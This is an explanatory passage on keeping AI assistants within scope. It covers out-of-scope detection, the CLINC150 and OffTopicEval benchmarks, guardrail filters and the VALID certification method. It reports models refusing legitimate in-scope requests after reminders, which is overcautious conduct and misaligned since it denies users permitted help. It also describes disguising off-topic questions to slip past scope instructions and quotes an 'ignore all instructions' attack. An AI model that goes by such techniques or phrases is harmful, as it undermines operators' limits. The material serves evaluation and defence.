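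A model built from the start for a narrow task has no such abilities to corrupt. If Epic had trained its sepsis model on thousands of deliberately wrong diagnoses, its sepsis scores would have been dangerous, but it still couldn't have produced any other kind of output.

The source of a model's narrowness therefore also matters for testing. Someone checking a sepsis model can reasonably test it only on sepsis. A team that tested its fine-tuned coding model only on programming could have found the security flaws and invented packages, but would have missed the advice to make quick money through violence.

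## Detecting requests outside a system's scope

A coding assistant can't give harmful advice about money if it declines every question that isn't about code. To do this, it needs software that recognizes out-of-scope requests. When the software misses one, the assistant answers a question that nobody tested it on.

### How a classifier chooses an intent

Many phone and chat assistants rely on an intent classifier, a narrow model that matches each request to one action on a fixed list. A bank's list might include checking a balance, transferring money and reporting a lost card. The classifier gives each intent k a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the K scores into probabilities:

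pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

If three intents score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the classifier picks the first. Like the digit reader, it has to pick an intent even if the customer has asked about football.

Developers can have the assistant decline a request when its highest probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the assistant would reply to this request that it can't help. A threshold is useful only if low probabilities tend to accompany wrong answers, as low AlphaFold confidence scores do for ordinary proteins. A question about football transfers might score 5 for transferring money, because of the word "transfer", and 1 and 0 for the other intents. The highest probability would then be 98%, so the assistant wouldn't decline.

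*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) describes two other families of methods. In one, a model learns to compress and rebuild ordinary requests, and the software flags any request the model rebuilds badly. The other uses general-purpose outlier detection to flag requests that lie far from the known ones.

### A test with 150 intents

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, the standard test of whether a system can detect out-of-scope requests. The dataset has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests, many of them close to a supported intent. For example, creating a contact for your mother is out of scope, even though sending her a text is in scope. People also had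 trouble with the distinction, and when the researchers asked online workers for out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

Larson and colleagues compared a threshold with two alternatives. One added "out of scope" as a 151st intent with its own training examples, and the other used a separate classifier to screen requests first. The table shows some results for the threshold and the added intent. Recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system caught.

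| Classifier | How it declines | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simple word-based model) | Extra intent, 100 examples | 91.0% | 14.5% |
| Rasa (a toolkit for building assistants) | Extra intent, 100 examples | 91.5% | 45.3% |
| Rasa | Extra intent, 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| BERT (a language model, fine-tuned) | Extra intent, 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
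| BERT | Extra intent, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT | Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |

No system caught more than 66% of out-of-scope requests. Accuracy on ordinary requests was a poor guide to recall on out-of-scope ones. With the same training examples, the support vector machine and Rasa were about equally accurate on ordinary requests, but Rasa caught three times as many out-of-scope requests. Thresholds could also be unstable. Halving the number of training examples per intent lowered the recall of Rasa's threshold from 31% to 1% but raised that of BERT's from 52% to 59%.

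*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, correctly classified 96.0% of in-scope requests after fine-tuning on the dataset, and caught 58.1% of out-of-scope requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model given only the list of intents, classified fewer in-scope requests correctly (89.2%) but caught far more of the out-of-scope ones (85.6%).

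Part of that difference may come from how readily each model refused requests. Judging from the F1 scores Rodrigues and Vas report, about 98% of RoBERTa's refusals were right, compared with 84% of Claude's. RoBERTa could catch more out-of-scope requests if its developers made it refuse more readily, but it would also refuse more in-scope ones. Rodrigues and Vas don't compare the two models at the same rate of wrong refusals.

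Another experiment simulated a company launching a new app. RoBERTa trained on 75 of the 150 intents and then received requests for the other 75. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% to zero, because it can't output a label it never trained on. Claude, given the list of intents for each set, scored about 94% on both. A developer can predict RoBERTa's failure with certainty, but a user of the new app would only see it do the wrong thing.

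### What refusals cost when most requests are ordinary

Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 requests, of which 200 are out of scope. Its detector rejects 60% of the out-of-scope requests (120) and misses the other 80. It also wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,800 in-scope requests (490). Only 120 of its 610 rejections, or about 20%, are correct.

The detector still lowers the share of out-of-scope requests among those the assistant answers from 2% to 0.9%. But for each one it catches, it turns away about four customers the assistant could have served. Most refusals are wrong because out-of-scope requests are rare, just as most sepsis alerts are false because sepsis is rare. In CLINC150's test set, 18% of requests are out of scope. At that rate, 72% of the same detector's refusals would be right, so a test set like this makes refusals look more trustworthy than they would be in an ordinary bank.

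The same conversion applies to the results from Rodrigues and Vas, assuming each model's error rates stay the same when only 2% of requests are out of scope.

| Out of 10,000 requests | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope, refused | 116 | 171 |
| Out of scope, answered anyway | 84 | 29 |
| Ordinary, wrongly refused | about 24 | about 340 |
| Ordinary, matched to the wrong intent | about 370 | about 710 |

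Claude misses fewer out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it has more silent failures in total, about 740 compared with 450, because it more often picks the wrong intent for an ordinary request. By this calculation, RoBERTa has fewer silent failures when less than about 11% of requests are out of scope. An operator might still choose Claude if wrong answers to out-of-scope requests do much more harm than the other errors.

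### Confidence far from the training data

A threshold can also fail for a mathematical reason. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

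Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The result moves outward in a straight line, and at some point it enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of each class k is a straight line too:

zₖ = α·vₖ + aₖ

As α grows, the class with the largest slope v eventually has the highest score, and its lead keeps growing, so softmax gives it a probability that approaches 100%. For two classes with equal offsets a and slopes that differ by 1, the top probability is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

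Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes. Some meaningless inputs will therefore exceed any threshold a developer sets. Rescaling the probabilities afterward, a common way to improve calibration, doesn't solve the problem.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, because brightness has a maximum, although networks can still be highly confident about images of random noise. A sentence can't be multiplied by ten either, and BERT isn't purely a ReLU network. The proof matters more for systems that take raw measurements. If someone enters a lab value in the wrong unit, making it a thousand times too high, a network may become more confident.

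Developers can make a classifier less confident on inputs far from its training data by changing the model or how it is trained. In a radial basis function network, each score depends on how close the input is to the training examples, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from all of them. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary networks to assign equal probabilities to noise images, which also made them less confident about several kinds of unrelated images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that becomes by far the most probable as the input moves away from the training data.

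### When a detector can't learn the boundary

Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are close to the training data, which is a harder problem. A detector usually learns from ordinary requests alone and then has to reject kinds of request it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when this is possible. They measure a detector by its risk

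R = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out

Here α is the share of inputs that are out of scope, R_in is the error rate on ordinary inputs and R_out is the error rate on out-of-scope inputs. In the example with 10,000 requests, α is 0.02, R_in is 5% (counting only wrong refusals) and R_out is 40%, so the risk is 5.7%. Detection is learnable if a single method's risk approaches the lowest possible risk as its training set grows, in every situation under consideration.

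Fang and colleagues proved that no method can detect out-of-scope requests in general if they overlap with in-scope ones. Someone who types only "transfer" to a banking assistant may want to move money or read football news, and more training examples won't help the assistant tell which.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even when in-scope and out-of-scope requests don't overlap, because the same training examples fit many different boundaries. For instance, if all of a bank's examples concern personal accounts, they don't show whether questions about business accounts are in scope. A detector that is right for one bank will be wrong for another that has the same examples but a different scope. They conclude that we shouldn't expect any one method to work everywhere.

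Models can learn to detect out-of-scope inputs under some conditions, for example when out-of-scope images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that a lack of overlap between the two kinds of input isn't enough to make detection learnable, even with no fixed limit on the number of examples. But it proves that detection is learnable when there is a gap between them.

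If every out-of-scope input is more than some known distance τ from every in-scope input, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It will never accept an out-of-scope input, and it will wrongly reject fewer in-scope inputs as the training set grows. If the in-scope region also has a limited size, developers can work out beforehand how many examples are enough.

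A model that reads handwritten digits has no such gap between digits and letters, because a handwritten O can look exactly like a zero. It's also hard to see how a bank could establish one between the requests its system supports and similar ones that it doesn't.

### Requests just outside the scope

Experiments confirm that out-of-scope requests are hardest to detect when they are close to the system's scope. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and similar models on requests from the right field that matched none of the supported intents, such as a banking question that a banking assistant can't handle. The models did poorly, especially when they had few training examples and had to tell very similar intents apart.

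*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) argues that near and distant cases are different problems. Distant cases require detecting something entirely new, while near cases require setting a limit on how much variation to accept within a known category. Methods that do well at one don't necessarily do well at the other. A company that tests its banking assistant with recipes and football scores may therefore learn little about how the assistant will handle a question about mortgages.

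Broad training helps systems detect both inputs that resemble those within their scope and inputs that are very different. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested how well models could distinguish a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories from another in ten different categories. The best earlier detector had an AUROC of 0.85. A model first trained on a large, varied image collection reached 0.96, and 0.99 when given ten labeled examples from each outside category. On a genetics benchmark, broad pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77. Another broadly trained model scored at least 0.996 when the outside images were very different, in this case photographs of house numbers.

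These gains may come partly from familiarity, since a large image collection probably includes many of the objects that the test treats as unknown. But broad training would help in the same way in practice, for instance by letting a digit reader recognize the letter B. For detecting out-of-scope requests, the evidence favors models with broader knowledge over those trained only on their own task.

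### General models given one job

Unlike a classifier, a general model that a company confines to one job can usually tell what a question is about, but it can also answer questions outside that job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline such questions when instructed to.

The researchers turned each model into 21 different assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. Each assistant had written instructions that described its role, what it may and must not do, how to resist manipulation, and what to reply to an out-of-scope request. It then received three kinds of request:

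- 50 in-scope questions, which ChatGPT wrote and three people checked.
- 3,351 plain off-topic questions, taken from a multiple-choice exam of factual knowledge.
- The same 3,351 questions in disguise. Another language model rewrote each one to look like part of the assistant's job without changing what it asked. For the medical scheduler, a math problem might become a question about how to space out a patient's appointments.

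The next table gives the English results for ten of the models.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 99.9% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 8% | 78% |
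| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |

Most of the models reliably refused plain off-topic questions but often failed to refuse disguised ones. Qwen3 235B refused 99% of the plain questions and 29% of the disguised ones, so a company that tested it only with plain questions would have greatly overestimated its ability to stay in scope. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both kinds while still accepting nearly all in-scope questions. General models can therefore keep to one job, at least on this test.

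It is much harder to forecast which models will do so. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more of the disguised questions than of the plain ones. Among Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning first, the 8-billion-weight version refused 46% of disguised questions, more than the 235-billion version. With reasoning turned on, the 30-billion version's refusal rate rose from 24% to 93%, while the 32-billion version's fell from 17% to 4%.

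Refusal rates also depended on the assistant's job. Llama 3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions as a human resources helper, but an average of 4% across all 21 jobs. A company that tested only the human resources helper would greatly overestimate how often the others refuse such questions.

The models were also more likely to fail again after one failure. Lei and colleagues took disguised questions that the human resources helper had answered and followed each with another off-topic question in the same conversation. Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for disguised questions and from 99.6% to 53% for plain ones. Mistral's fell from 93% to 29% for disguised questions, but it still refused nearly all plain ones.

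All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and results for 2026 models on the same questions are hard to find. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how much models can differ than of how well a current one would do. The exam questions were also harmless, so a bank might not mind its assistant answering one, apart from the cost of the computing.

### Two reminders

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each of which adds a sentence after the user's question. Q-ground tells the model to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, which should remove the disguise. P-ground tells the model to disregard the preceding text and return to its original instructions before responding.

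Each cell in the table shows the share of in-scope questions accepted, followed by the share of disguised questions refused.

| Model | No reminder | Simplify the question | Return to the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% / 4% | 91% / 37% | 98% / 85% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85% / 24% | 89% / 73% | 86% / 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% / 18% | 93% / 19% | 37% / 69% |
| GPT-5 | 99% / 63% | 98% / 75% | 98% / 73% |
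| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% / 37% | 82% / 71% | 57% / 94% |

The reminder to return to the instructions almost solved the problem for Llama and Qwen3, but it made Gemma refuse most of the questions it was supposed to answer, much as a safety reminder did to MedGemma in the hospital robot test. With the same reminder, Mistral accepted slightly more in-scope questions in English, but in Chinese the share it accepted fell from 75% to 30%. These reminders are easy to add, but a company has to test each one on its own model, assistant and language before relying on it.

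### A filter with a list of allowed requests

Many companies put a separate filter in front of the main model. The Protein Data Bank's help desk, which answers scientists' questions about submitting protein structures, also uses one. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes how a short call to a language model first screens out messages on other topics. As a second safeguard, the main model is instructed to say when the retrieved passages aren't sufficient to answer an on-topic question, and to send the user to the support team. UpToDate Expert AI presumably also has to decline questions that its documents don't cover.

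How well such a filter works depends heavily on how its developers describe the scope. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that Uber uses for its customer-facing assistants. A language model allows or blocks each request based on a description of what the assistant is for, and checks the assistant's reply in the same way. The researchers tested several kinds of description on messages to and from four assistants, for office work, team chat, banking and travel.

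| What the filter receives | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% | 92.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 87.2% |
| A list of allowed requests | 83.3% | at least 96.8% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | at least 96.8% |

The filter easily recognized attacks, such as an order to ignore all instructions, with any description. Out-of-scope messages were harder to recognize, and the hardest were requests that would have been fine for another assistant, such as a flight booking sent to a bank's assistant. A list of forbidden requests does little to catch these because listing everything a bank assistant should do is much easier than listing everything it shouldn't, which nobody can do completely. Adding the forbidden list to the revised allowed list raised detection slightly but increased the share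 of legitimate messages that the filter blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

Pal and colleagues revised the list by studying the filter's mistakes, so some of the last gain could come from fitting the list to the test, although they also report a check on separate messages. At the rates measured with the revised list, the filter would catch 187 of the 200 out-of-scope requests in the earlier example and wrongly block about 350 ordinary ones. On samples of one assistant's real traffic, the same model blocked no more than 1% of legitimate requests, which would reduce the 350 to at most 98.

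Uber also needed a fast filter, because customers wait while it runs. The smallest model the team tried was the fastest but approved only 49% of the most common legitimate requests. The model they chose approved all of them, but it let through 15% of attacks in that comparison, about twice as many as one of the slower models.

### A small model that limits a large one

A filter that did well in tests can still fail against a new attack. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a method that limits how likely an off-topic answer is, whatever the user types. It pairs a capable general model with a small guide model that is trained from scratch on text from one field and is never given the user's question.

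1. The general model L writes an answer y to the question x.
2. The software calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives to this exact answer after reading the question, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same words on their own.
3. It accepts the answer if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] is at most k·N, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a limit that the developers choose.
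4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total. If the software rejects every attempt, the system declines to answer.

For the combined system M, this gives the bound

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The limit holds because, on a single attempt, the system can return y only if the software accepts it, which requires L(y|x) to be at most 2^(kN)·G(y). With T attempts, the chance is at most T times as large. This limit does not depend on the question, so rewording the question cannot raise it. An attacker who makes L more likely to give a particular off-topic answer also increases the ratio in step 3, which makes the software more likely to reject that answer.

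Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, k is 5 and T is 1. If the answer is off topic, the guide might give each token a probability of about 1 in 1,000, or 2^(−10). The bound is then 2^100 · 2^(−200) = 2^(−100), or about 1 in 10^30. If the answer is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 8, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the system.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the general model and a guide about one-fortieth its size. The off-topic questions and answers covered other subjects, such as geography. Used as an ordinary detector at the best setting of k, the ratio rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of medical ones.

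A stronger guarantee requires a smaller k, which leads to more wrong refusals. The system had to reject 15% of legitimate medical answers to keep the probability of each off-topic answer in the test set at or below 10^(−5). Another test measured how many questions on a medical benchmark the system could answer correctly under each guarantee.

| Limit on any off-topic answer in the test set | Benchmark score |
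|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^(−5) | 66.7% |
| 10^(−10) | 47.7% |

The system lost about one correct answer in 11 under the weaker guarantee and about one in three under the stronger one. Emde and colleagues calculate that an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one out-of-scope answer a year needs a limit of about 10^(−9), which is much closer to the stronger guarantee. Allowing more attempts per question recovers some of the lost answers and weakens the guarantee only slightly, but it takes more computation.

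The limit also applies to each exact answer separately. If 100,000 wordings of the same off-topic answer each have a limit of 10^(−5), the chance of getting one of them could be as high as 100%. Adding up the limits for all possible off-topic answers isn't practical, so Emde and colleagues report the worst case in a finite test set. An operator can't read that figure as the total chance that the system will go off topic.

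Even so, VALID comes closer than the other methods here to giving a general model the kind of exclusion that AlphaFold has by construction. It limits the subject of answers rather than their quality, because the guide has very little knowledge. The guide also can't detect when an answer fits the field but not the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that might correctly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to file a tax report, but might also accept that answer when someone asks how often to shower. They suggest training the general model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the word "shower" would make the guide more likely to reject it. That doesn't help with a medical answer that names the right drug and the wrong dose, since the guide may assign the right and wrong doses similar probabilities.
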